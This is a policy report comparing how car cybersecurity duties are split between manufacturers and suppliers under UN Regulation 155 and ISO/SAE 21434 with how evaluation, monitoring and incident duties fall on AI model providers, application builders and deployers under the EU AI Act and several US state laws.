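# Dividing safety duties between AI model providers and the companies that build on their models: what car cybersecurity contracts suggest

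## The two supply chains and the duties to be divided

A modern car contains dozens of small computers. Its manufacturer buys most of them, along with most of their software, from suppliers, who buy chips and software from other suppliers. A security flaw in one company's code can therefore end up in a car that another company sells. Since 2021, the international standard ISO/SAE 21434 has called for customer and supplier to write down, in a contract document called the interface agreement, who does which cybersecurity task. UN Regulation 155 makes the vehicle manufacturer answer to a public authority for the security of the whole vehicle.

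AI products also come from supply chains. One company trains a general-purpose model, another may train it further on specialist material, a third builds an application on it, and a fourth deploys the application. Somebody has to test the product, monitor it in use, and respond when something goes wrong. The car industry has been dividing jobs like these between companies for several years. How far its experience can guide AI companies depends partly on how similar the two chains are.

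### One car part and its makers

An infotainment unit is the computer behind a car's dashboard screen that runs the navigation, music and phone calls. The Škoda Superb III has one from the MIB3 family, which Škoda's owner, Volkswagen Group, uses across several of its brands. Volkswagen Group buys these units from suppliers that include Preh Car Connect, LG and Aptiv, according to Security Affairs' *Multiple flaws in Volkswagen Group’s infotainment unit allow for vehicle compromise*. In this supply chain, Volkswagen Group is the vehicle manufacturer, or OEM (original equipment manufacturer). Preh Car Connect is a tier-1 supplier because it sells directly to Volkswagen Group, and a company that sells parts or software to Preh Car Connect is a tier-2 supplier.

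ASRG's security advisory *Vulnerabilities in Volkswagen MIB3 Infotainment (Part 2)* (2025) shows some of what is inside the Preh Car Connect unit: a main chip from Renesas, start-up software built on Renesas's firmware, the Linux operating system, and libjpeg, a free library for opening pictures. It describes twelve flaws that the security firm PCAutomotive found in the unit. More than 1.4 million affected cars were on sale in 2022 alone.

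One flaw came from how the unit's phone program used libjpeg, an image library. When a driver pairs a phone, the unit copies the phone's contacts, including their photographs, and uses libjpeg to shrink each photograph. The phone program set aside 16 kilobytes of memory for a row of the picture, but libjpeg could write almost 32. An attacker who had paired a device could send an oversized photograph and then run their own code on the unit. A test of libjpeg alone would probably have missed the flaw. PCAutomotive reported its findings to Volkswagen in March 2023, and early in 2024 Volkswagen told the firm that the repairs were done.

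Bluetooth software can come from yet another company. OpenSynergy sells a ready-made package, Blue SDK, which runs in the infotainment units of competing carmakers. PCAutomotive, by then renamed PCA Cyber Security, found four flaws in it and called them PerfektBlue. Doyle (2025) reported in *PerfektBlue* that the researchers worked from compiled code, without the source. According to heise online's *PerfektBlue*, they confirmed the flaws on units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda (the Škoda unit was an MIB3).

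OpenSynergy says in its statement *PerfektBlue* (2025) that it learned of the flaws in May 2024 and supplied patches to its customers that September. Carmakers then had to include the patch in their own updates and send those out. According to heise online, the owner usually has to accept the update, or take the car to a workshop if it cannot receive updates over the air. The same article rates an attack as unlikely, because the attacker has to be close by and the victim has to agree to the pairing. But a patch for a more dangerous flaw in the same package would have had to go through the same steps.

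The roles are not always this clear. Visteon manufactured the infotainment computer in certain Mazdas, but Johnson Controls first developed its software, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple vulnerabilities in the Mazda in vehicle infotainment IVI system* (2024). Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Harman Becker MGU21 Bluetooth Improper Input Validation Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in the Bluetooth software of a chipset inside a Harman Becker unit. Nearly four months after receiving the report, the vendor replied that a third party would not be fixing it. Oka and Vinzenz (2026) write in *Collaborative Cybersecurity in a Shifting Automotive Supply Chain* that the hierarchy of manufacturer, tier 1 and tier 2 is itself breaking down, as cars come to depend on software that several companies develop together and release quickly.

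### From model provider to user

The AI chain starts with a model provider, which trains a general-purpose model such as the language models behind chatbots. The provider may run the model on its own computers or leave that to a hosting service, often a large cloud company. Customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text over the internet and get text back. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) report in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that these services usually charge for each call, do little or no checking of who the customer is and what it wants the model for, and use a standard contract, at least for smaller customers.

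A fine-tuner trains somebody else's model further, for example on medical text. An application builder turns a model into a product by adding an interface, data, tools and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with what the user types). Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that model providers are unlikely to have the capacity or the knowledge of each sector to do all this adapting themselves. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system, and the user is the person who types into it. These names vary between authors. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the companies in the middle of the supply chain "deployers", while the EU's AI Act uses that word, as this report does, for the organisation that uses the system.

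Not every AI product involves all these companies. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that rely on another company's API, and systems that a developer builds or fine-tunes for a particular customer. A model made to order most resembles the infotainment unit, since the customer can say what it needs before the work begins. An API model resembles the unit less, because it stays on the provider's computers, where the provider can change or withdraw it, whereas Preh Car Connect's unit leaves the factory and goes into a car.

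One firm can also fill several roles in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracts relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and describes the result as a network more than a line. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. The map is densest around the 36 model providers from which the search began, and it leaves out private deals. Still, the overlap it shows is a good reason to attach duties to roles rather than companies. A firm that sells a chatbot running on its own model has both the provider's duties and the application builder's.

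Some providers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. After an open-weight release, the provider does not run the model day to day, sees none of the conversations, and cannot replace the copies that other people hold. Williams and colleagues add that the risk from later modifications may be greater when the weights are public.

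### Evaluation, monitoring and incidents

The duties fall into three groups. Evaluation is testing before release, and it can cover the model alone (model-level evaluation) or the finished application in the setting where people will use it (system-level evaluation). Only system-level evaluation is likely to catch a fault like the libjpeg flaw. Monitoring is watching the system after release for failures, misuse and changes in behaviour. Incident duties begin when something goes wrong, and include repairing the fault and telling the people who need to know.

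A company can be "responsible" for one of these duties in several senses. Its own staff may have to run the test or write the patch. It may have to answer to a regulator, which can demand an explanation and impose a penalty whoever did the work. Cobbe and colleagues use "accountability" in roughly this sense, for an arrangement in which one party gives an account of itself to a forum that can impose consequences. Or the company may have to pay when somebody is harmed. With a car, a supplier's engineers might write the patch, the vehicle manufacturer would answer to the approval authority, and an injured driver might sue either of them.

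A contract can divide tasks largely as the parties like, but it has less power over who is legally responsible for them. Under EU data protection law, most duties fall on the "controller", the party that actually controls how personal data are used, and far fewer fall on a "processor" that acts on the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI service providers typically call themselves processors in their contracts, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh such labels, but this only helps once someone brings a case or opens an investigation.

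### A clinic's appointment assistant

In an invented example, a clinic uses an assistant that reads patients' messages, offers them appointments and is supposed to pass anything urgent to a nurse. The clinic is the deployer. It bought the assistant from an application builder, which built it on a medical fine-tune of a model provider's general-purpose model.

| Party | What it knows best | What it can change |
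|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained and tested the original model | The original model, except for copies that others have downloaded |
| Fine-tuner | The medical text it added, and its own tests | The fine-tuned model |
| Application builder | The system prompt, the link to the calendar, the rule for urgent messages | All of those, and the choice of model |
| Clinic | Its patients, its staff, what happens to a message after it arrives | Its own procedures, and whether to use the assistant at all |

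Suppose a patient writes that her chest feels tight when she climbs the stairs, and the assistant offers her an appointment next Thursday. The clinic is most likely to notice the mistake, though perhaps only after the appointment date. It cannot tell whether the cause is an update to the original model, something in the fine-tuning, or a line in the system prompt about filling empty slots. The application builder can rewrite the prompt, but that may not fix the problem. The model provider might be able to make the model more alert to such messages in general, but it may not know the clinic exists.

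So the company that knows the component, the one that knows how it is used and the one that can repair it are often different. The same was true of PerfektBlue, where OpenSynergy could correct the code but had no way to get the correction into a car. Brown concludes that organisations at the bottom of an AI chain need a way to report problems back up to the supplier best placed to fix them.

### The accountability horizon

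Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a given actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing past that. Even within the horizon, its information is incomplete. Providers may not know how customers use their models, and customers typically have no access to the model and little information about its training and testing.

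Assessing the risk of an AI system requires knowing how it was produced, where it is running and for what purpose. They argue that in many cases no single actor knows enough about both the system's production and its use, or has enough control over both, to assess the risk reliably. Providers also update their models regularly, so a customer's assessment can go out of date without the customer noticing. They suggest remedies such as "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, and technical monitoring for misuse, but they expect these to give a view of only one or two steps in the supply chain.

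The paper analyses how these services work but does not measure how many real chains are this opaque. A later paper, *Position is Power* (2025), gives the example of system prompts, where several organisations in a chain can each add instructions to the same model but see only their own. The builder of the clinic's application might write a careful rule about chest pain without knowing that a company further up the chain had added a conflicting instruction.

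Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may know about the risk and keep quiet, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies work together, and so show up only in use. A disclosure clause in a contract would help in the first case, but it does little about a risk that nobody has found yet. Finding those risks requires testing the combined system, and someone has to be responsible for that testing.

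### How developers see their own part

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but mostly they did not think it was their job to close the gaps between companies. They thought dealing with the harm was up to someone else, almost always elsewhere in the supply chain.

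Where the engineers placed responsibility depended on their position in the supply chain. One, who worked on general-purpose tools, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer had started making gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing components, said he was not fully responsible for the underlying framework and that final responsibility lay with the client who would run the service. A technical lead at a company that builds virtual-reality products for defence customers was much closer to the end use, and he was glad that programme managers stood between him and the product's users.

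Widder and Nafus trace this largely to modularity, the common and useful practice of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing how the others work. The habit of not looking inside other parts extends to other companies in the supply chain. It also affects who does the paperwork. Some teams gave their ethics assessments and model cards (short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits) to contractors, and one engineer described filling in a form with questions about data storage that his team could not answer.

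The sample was only 27 people, recruited partly through existing contacts and before ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are today. Not everyone in the sample shared them, either. One team had removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection tool into one that identifies people, though the team knew a determined customer could still do it.

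Widder and Nafus discuss several remedies. One is to leave modular work as it is and let each developer add what they know to a document that travels with the model. Another is to give up modularity and build software with the people it will affect, which is slow. A middle option is to strengthen the connections between companies by backing the documents with contractual obligations and having customers routinely question their suppliers, which Widder and Nafus say is common in supply chains for physical goods.

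## Who answers to the regulator: one manufacturer or several companies

UN Regulation 155 holds only the vehicle manufacturer answerable for a car's cybersecurity, while AI laws mostly spread duties across several companies. The EU's AI Act has rules for model providers, companies that sell finished AI systems, and deployers. California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models. Colorado's new law covers developers and deployers of software that helps make decisions such as who gets a loan or medical care.

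### The manufacturer's two approvals

Before it can sell a new type of car, a manufacturer needs a certificate for the company and an approval for the car. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the UN commission under which countries negotiate vehicle rules, contains the rules for both.

The certificate covers the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for handling the risk of attack. The manufacturer sends a national approval authority documents describing the system and signs a declaration that the processes are in place and will be maintained. It then has to show that it can find and rate risks, test vehicles, keep its risk assessment current, and detect and respond to attacks. These processes must run from development until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency,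 explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that its audits of manufacturers involve interviews as well as paperwork. A certificate is valid for at most three years.

With a valid certificate, the manufacturer can apply for type approval of a particular vehicle. It submits a description of the vehicle's electronics, its risk assessment results, the protective measures it took, its test results, and an account of how it considered the supply chain. The risk assessment must cover the individual parts, the interactions between them, and the car's connections to outside systems. The authority, or a testing body that works for it, checks the documents and then tests a vehicle to see whether the measures are in place.

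The requirement to assess interactions matters for faults like the libjpeg flaw in Volkswagen's MIB3 unit. But the authority tests only a sample of the measures, mainly against the risks that the manufacturer rated as high, so it could easily miss such a flaw. The system therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's own testing.

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped the risk assessment, left an identified risk without proportionate protection, or tested too little. It must also refuse if the manufacturer has not given it enough information to judge the vehicle's security.

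A manufacturer can also lose approval later. It must report on its monitoring at least once a year, and the authority can check at any time whether its management system still meets the requirements. If the system does not, the authority must withdraw the certificate. The regulation treats the loss or expiry of a certificate as a change to the approvals of the cars developed under it, and the authority then decides whether those approvals can stand. The authority may also withdraw a type approval directly if the manufacturer breaks the rules or sample vehicles fail, and it must tell the other countries that apply the regulation.

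In the EU, these rules have applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and, since 7 July 2024, to already approved types as well. For cars built in small series, the Vehicle Certification Agency gives the corresponding dates as July 2024 and July 2026.

### How the rules reach suppliers

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. A supplier such as Preh Car Connect cannot get its own management system certified or its infotainment unit approved, however secure they are. Instead, three paragraphs of the regulation require the manufacturer to deal with its suppliers.

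To get the certificate, the manufacturer has to show how its management system will handle its dependence on contracted suppliers, service providers and its own subsidiaries (paragraph 7.2.2.5). For type approval, it must identify and manage the supplier-related risks of the particular vehicle (paragraph 7.3.2). The authority must check that the manufacturer has collected and verified the necessary information "through the supply chain" (paragraph 5.1.1(a)). The word "verified" suggests that forwarding a supplier's assurances is not enough.

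If Volkswagen applied today for approval of a new model with an MIB3 unit, it would have to show a general process for dealing with suppliers like Preh Car Connect, and then list the risks that the unit brings to that model. To list them, it would need to know that the unit contains third-party Bluetooth software or a third-party image library, which it could learn only from the supplier or by taking the unit apart.

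The regulation does not specify how the manufacturer should get such information. The Vehicle Certification Agency expects the manufacturer to work out which suppliers could introduce a risk and to give them written security requirements. The agency says that a UN interpretation document introduces contracts for this purpose, and that the standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes what the agreements should cover. It advises suppliers to ask their customers what they want, and warns that requirements may differ between manufacturers. A company that sells the same Bluetooth software to several carmakers may therefore have to meet several sets of requirements.

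The regulation mentions suppliers once as holders of information. If the information is confidential, the manufacturer "or their suppliers" must give the authority enough for its checks, and the authority must keep it confidential. This seems to allow a supplier to show trade secrets to the authority without showing them to the manufacturer. But the regulation contains no penalty for a supplier that refuses, and the manufacturer would be the one to go without approval.

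### The 2026 talks on approving components

Some countries would like component makers to be able to get their own approvals. The UK submitted a proposal on the cybersecurity of "separate technical units" in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of working papers, *UN Regulation No. 155*. The idea that emerged was to split Regulation 155 into three parts, covering the approval of vehicles, of components, and of the installation of approved components in vehicles. A component maker with its own approval would answer directly to an authority.

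A June 2026 working paper on what this would take, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), found that the risk assessment must leave no gaps between the three parts, which manufacturers would find difficult to ensure alone. They would need contracts to share information about vulnerabilities. For components that send data to the vehicle or control it, the vehicle manufacturer and the installer would have to analyse the risks jointly. The paper also called for a clearer division of responsibilities and for information sharing between approval authorities. A part with only a mechanical connection and a power supply would not need a new approval.

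Another June paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, answered questions about the scheme. The vehicle would need its own approval before anyone could add an approved component. If different authorities approved the vehicle and the component, each would recognise the other's decision. The component maker would have to tell the vehicle manufacturer when it would stop supporting its product, and the companies would need agreements on sharing data. Nobody would have to repeat the risk assessment for the whole vehicle after the installation. That would save a lot of work, but it is safe only if the component cannot create new risks in combination with the rest of the car.

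CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, objected to part of the plan. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Component/STU type approval under UN R155*, it said that parts needed for a vehicle's first approval should not go through a separate approval. CLEPA argued that a car's security depends on how its systems interact, and that only the manufacturer can see the whole architecture. Its members have an interest in the outcome, since they would apply for the extra approvals, but the MIB3 flaw supports their argument.

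By September the proposal was much narrower. A new concept paper, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), dropped separate technical units as a first step. It covered only components that draw power from the vehicle, or read its data through interfaces that already have approval. It would not cover an infotainment unit in a new car. Talks were continuing when the responsible UN working party met in mid-September, according to the session report in the same source. Other changes, including guidance on converted vehicles, go to a vote in March 2027.

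Even the more ambitious version would have kept the contracts between companies. An approval can establish that a component was secure when the authority assessed it, but the vehicle manufacturer still has to learn about vulnerabilities found later.

### The EU AI Act's duty-holders

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems, which are the products that people use. A "provider" under the Act can therefore be the company that trained a model or the one that sells a finished system. In the clinic example from the previous section, the model provider and the application builder are both providers, and the clinic is a deployer.

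The European Commission's *Article 53* requires all model providers to document how they trained and tested the model and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that want to build the model into their systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. They also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the documentation for the authorities or for these companies, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

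Systemic risks come from the most capable models and could spread widely through the products built on them. The EU AI Act identifies such models partly by the computing power used to train them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out their providers' extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

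The Act's main requirements for finished products apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk because it is a product already covered by certain EU product laws, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it accurate, enable human oversight and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The provider also needs a plan for monitoring the system after the sale, and a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and access it needs from them.

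These duties make the application builder rather like a vehicle manufacturer, because it has to answer for the whole system, including a model that somebody else trained. One difference from Regulation 155 is that the model provider has a legal duty to help the builder.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authority and stop using it. Regulation 155 places no comparable duties on car owners and does not oblige them to accept security updates.

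The fine-tuner's position is less clear. A company that modifies a model can become a provider in its own right, but Teichmann describes the point at which this happens as one of the Act's biggest grey areas.

### When the duties start, and who supervises them

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which were due to start in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones the duties of both deployers and system providers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)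 explains that the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess the systems.

For now, the Act covers model providers much better than the companies that build on their models. A model provider already has to document its model for those companies, but a company that builds a high-risk medical product does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for that product. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may already apply.

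The companies also have different supervisors. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises most systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes this as a significant expansion of the office's powers. National authorities generally supervise the other companies, including deployers outside the group. They also supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices, even if one company made both the model and the product.

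Gardhouse and colleagues think this division could delay action against AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. An agent's failure may involve the model, the tools a builder added and a deployer's instructions, and it may be unclear which authority should investigate. The same could happen with the clinic's simpler assistant.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both focus on the companies that train the most powerful models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York adopted California's rules on which companies are covered. Both laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put further duties on "large" developers.

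New York and California require developers to publish the same kinds of documents and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must have a framework for managing these risks and must disclose the results of their assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what a frontier developer in New York must publish by the time it releases a model, including the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company.

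New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it and take reports of serious incidents from developers and the public. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. A company that only builds an application on someone else's frontier model also has none of the developer's duties.

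Colorado started from the other end of the supply chain, with decisions about individual people. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists health care, jobs, housing and insurance among the areas covered.

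Colorado requires both AI developers and deployers to keep records for three years. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that they must also document and pass on information such as the categories of training data and the system's limits. The old law would have required more of developers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that they would have had to tell deployers about known harmful uses, and to report known risks of discrimination to deployers and the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering them.

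Under the new law, a deployer has 30 days after a decision goes against someone to explain it in plain language, including the tool's role. It must also give the person a simple way to request further details, such as the tool's name, version and developer. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

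### The clinic's assistant under each design

Who would have to answer for the message about chest tightness that the assistant failed to pass to a nurse depends on the law.

| Rules | Who answers, and for what | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A version of Regulation 155 for AI | The application builder, for the whole assistant | An approval authority |
| EU AI Act, if the assistant is high-risk | The model provider for the model, the builder for the assistant, the clinic for how it uses the assistant | The AI Office for the model, national authorities for the rest |
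| EU AI Act, if it is not high-risk | Mainly the model provider, for the model | The AI Office |
| California and New York | The model provider, if it is a frontier developer | State authorities |
| Colorado | The assistant's developer and the clinic, if the law covers this kind of decision | The attorney general |

No law like Regulation 155 exists for such assistants. The application builder most resembles the vehicle manufacturer, because it sells the finished product and chose the model. Under a similar law, it would need a certificate for how it manages risks, and then an approval for the assistant. To get that approval, it would have to test whether the complete assistant recognises urgent messages, and collect and check information about the model and the medical fine-tune. After the mistake, the authority would ask the builder for an explanation, and the builder could not defend itself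 by saying that the fault was in the model.

However, the builder might be unable to find out. Volkswagen Group can make a supplier's cooperation a condition of a large order, but a small software company usually has to accept the model provider's standard terms. If the provider will not explain what changed in its last update, the authority can take the assistant off the market but has no power over the provider. The builder also would not have much control over what happens inside the clinic. If the assistant did mark the message as urgent but nobody read the inbox over the weekend, the builder could design a better alert but could not make anyone look at it.

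Under the EU AI Act, a lot depends on whether the assistant is high-risk. It may be if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if its sorting of messages amounts to emergency patient triage, which Annex III lists. The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component in regulated products to exclude software that only makes a service more convenient or efficient. Software whose failure would endanger health still counts. If an assistant watches for emergencies as well as filling appointment slots, its builder would probably have trouble arguing that it only adds convenience or efficiency.

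If the assistant is high-risk, once the rules apply the clinic would have to report a serious incident to the builder immediately, and then to the authorities. The clinic would also have to stop using the assistant if it had reason to think the assistant was dangerous even when staff followed the instructions. The builder would have to investigate and correct the system, and could draw on the model provider's documentation and its own written agreements with suppliers. Even if a model update and a line in the system prompt had together caused the mistake, the builder would be responsible for the result, much like a vehicle manufacturer.

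If the assistant is not high-risk, the Act does not require anyone to test the complete system for this kind of mistake. The model provider might have documented its model well without considering appointment slots.

The California and New York laws would add little here because they cover catastrophic harm, not one patient's missed heart problem. Colorado's law might apply, since it covers health care. But no one refused the patient treatment, and it is unclear whether a late appointment would count as a decision against her. If it did, she could learn the name of the assistant's developer, one step up the supply chain, but probably not the name of the model provider.

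### For and against a single answerable company

The main advantage of holding one company answerable is that no risk can fall outside every company's duties. When several companies each have a limited duty, all can meet their duties and still leave a fault that none of them looked for. The AI engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed tended to assume that dealing with harm was somebody else's job. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem" and argue that making providers disclose information does not solve it. A company that answers for the finished product cannot pass the problem on so easily, and has a reason to test how the parts work together. The public authority also knows where to send its questions.

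One objection is that a law can make a company answerable without making it better informed about its suppliers' code or models. Regulation 155 partly addresses this. The authority must refuse approval when it lacks information, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to demand that information from its suppliers, and to buy elsewhere if they will not provide it.

That only works for customers with some bargaining power. If a few models are much better than the rest, a small builder cannot credibly threaten to leave, and its provider might rather lose a few medical customers than answer their questions. A rule that blocked every product built on an undocumented model could put pressure on providers, because they would lose many customers at once, but it would hurt small builders until the providers gave in. A direct legal duty to supply the information, like the one in Article 53, seems more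 reliable.

Another objection is that a single company may not control all the risks. Teichmann argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, so that each company deals with the risks it can foresee and act on. The model provider cannot make sure that a nurse reads the clinic's messages, and the clinic cannot retrain the model. Supporters of a single answerable company can reply that answering for a task is different from carrying it out. Volkswagen did not write OpenSynergy's patch, but it still had to get the patch into its cars. This reply is good where the answerable company can choose and instruct its suppliers. It is weaker for the clinic's inbox, because the builder does not choose the clinic's staff.

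Some risks arise without a finished application. Someone might use a model directly through its API to help plan an attack, or download an open-weight model and run it at home. No company further down the chain then fills the role of the vehicle manufacturer. It makes sense for California and New York to put the duty on the developer, which is the only company that can test the model for such dangers before release.

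This does not mean the developer should answer for every application as well. It cannot know every clinic's appointment rules, and if it had to check them all, it would probably forbid medical uses or charge a great deal for them. For a finished product, it seems better to have one company answer for the whole, and to require by law that its suppliers give it the information it needs and that deployers report what they see. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are close to this, but they do not apply yet, and a builder whose product falls outside the high-risk category has no such responsibility.

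Either approach can create extra work. Each new duty-holder means more documents and another company for the authorities to understand. But under Regulation 155, several carmakers may separately examine the same Bluetooth software, each with its own requirements. A component approval would let an authority examine the software once, although CLEPA pointed out that the result may not apply to a different car.

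Even under Regulation 155, a manufacturer may have to deal with two authorities, because one country's authority can currently certify the management system while another's approves the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to require the same authority for both. Germany made the proposal, according to the minutes GlobalAutoRegs summarises, and the working group planned a separate meeting to discuss it.

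## The contract that assigns each security task in a car project

UN Regulation 155 leaves open how to manage supplier risks, and the car industry usually follows clause 7 of the standard ISO/SAE 21434. The customer checks whether a supplier can do the security work, asks it for a quotation, and signs an interface agreement that assigns each task.

The standard, published as ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers a part from the first concept to the end of support. The "customer" in clause 7 can be a vehicle manufacturer buying from a tier-1 supplier, or a tier-1 supplier buying from a tier-2 supplier. No law requires either of them to use the standard, but the industry adopted it quickly, and a UN interpretation document treats it as a good way to meet at least part of Regulation 155 (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, 2023).

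### Choosing a supplier

The customer first checks whether a supplier can do the work. The supplier provides a collection of evidence about how it manages security, which Upstream's *Supply Chain Strategies* calls a "record of capability".

VDA's *Automotive SPICE for Cybersecurity Process Reference and Assessment Model* (2025) describes this check in more detail. VDA is the German automotive industry association, whose members include both manufacturers and suppliers. The customer first sets its criteria, which may include whether the supplier can analyse threats and find vulnerabilities, whether it can support the part once cars are on the road, and how it performed in earlier projects. The customer then collects evidence, such as audit results and earlier assessments, and draws up a shortlist.

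This evidence mostly concerns how the supplier works. An assessment under VDA's model does not include an in-depth technical analysis, so a supplier with excellent procedures could pass and still deliver a phone program that sets aside too little memory for a photograph.

Next, the customer sends the shortlisted suppliers a request for quotation, which describes the job and invites them to bid. If the evaluation found weaknesses in a supplier's security work, the request includes a plan for correcting them, and the final agreement also covers the corrections. A supplier can therefore win the contract before it has corrected those weaknesses.

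This flexibility is useful because customers rarely choose a supplier for its security. Wilson (2022), an engineer at the self-driving car company Motional, writes in *Yours, Mine, and Ours* that they choose mainly based on what the part can do. A customer may knowingly pick a supplier that lacks the expertise for some security tasks. The customer can then give the supplier guidance, recommend an outside firm, or pay extra for work that the supplier could do but does not currently do.

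In the AVCDL, Motional's published development process, the customer and supplier settle their responsibilities during the quotation phase, according to the AVCDL's *Supply Chain Material*. The responsibilities run from creating the part to taking it out of service. That is a good time to settle them, because the supplier can still include the work in its price and the customer can still choose another supplier. A small application builder that signs up for a model on the provider's standard terms has no quotation phase.

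### What the agreement contains

Wilson lists seven elements that the standard requires in an interface agreement:

- Contact details for each company.
- The security tasks, and who is responsible for each.
- Tailoring, which means the tasks from the standard that this project will leave out or do differently.
- The work products, which are the documents that the tasks produce, such as a test report.
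- The information that the companies will share.
- Milestones.
- The period for which the agreement applies.

The last item matters more for security than for ordinary faults. Newly published research may make a Bluetooth program less secure after delivery, but it does not make a brake part that met its safety requirements less safe. Grimm and colleagues note that a security agreement, unlike one for functional safety (the prevention of harm from malfunctions), has to cover a long relationship after development ends.

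Wilson's version of the agreement also gives every shared document a confidentiality level, so that engineers can exchange sensitive findings without worrying about where they will end up. It has space to record what the two companies discussed about each task, which could otherwise be lost when people change jobs.

Wilson describes the finished document as legally binding and advises companies to allow time for their legal and management departments to debate it. A supplier that skips a promised test has therefore broken a contract, even though following the standard was voluntary.

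### VDA's responsibility matrix

Most of the detail goes into a responsibility matrix, a table with one row for each task. VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021) recommends a ready-made matrix that covers clauses 5 to 15 of the standard. Each row names a work product and shows which company is responsible for it, which approves it, which supports the work and which only receives information.

"Responsible" here means doing the work, not answering to the approval authority. The letter "A" stands for "accountable" in ISO/SAE 21434, but in VDA's matrix it marks the company that approves the other's work. Two companies filling in the same table from different templates could therefore mean different things by "A".

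These six rows show how VDA divides the work between a vehicle manufacturer and a tier-1 supplier:

| Work product | Who is responsible | What VDA's notes add |
|---|---|---|
| Sources for security monitoring | Both | Each company selects its own sources |
| Threat analysis and risk assessment | Both | The manufacturer answers for its own assessment, and the supplier checks it against a generic one |
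| Integration and verification reports | Supplier | They may cover attack tests, known vulnerabilities and a list of the part's hardware and software |
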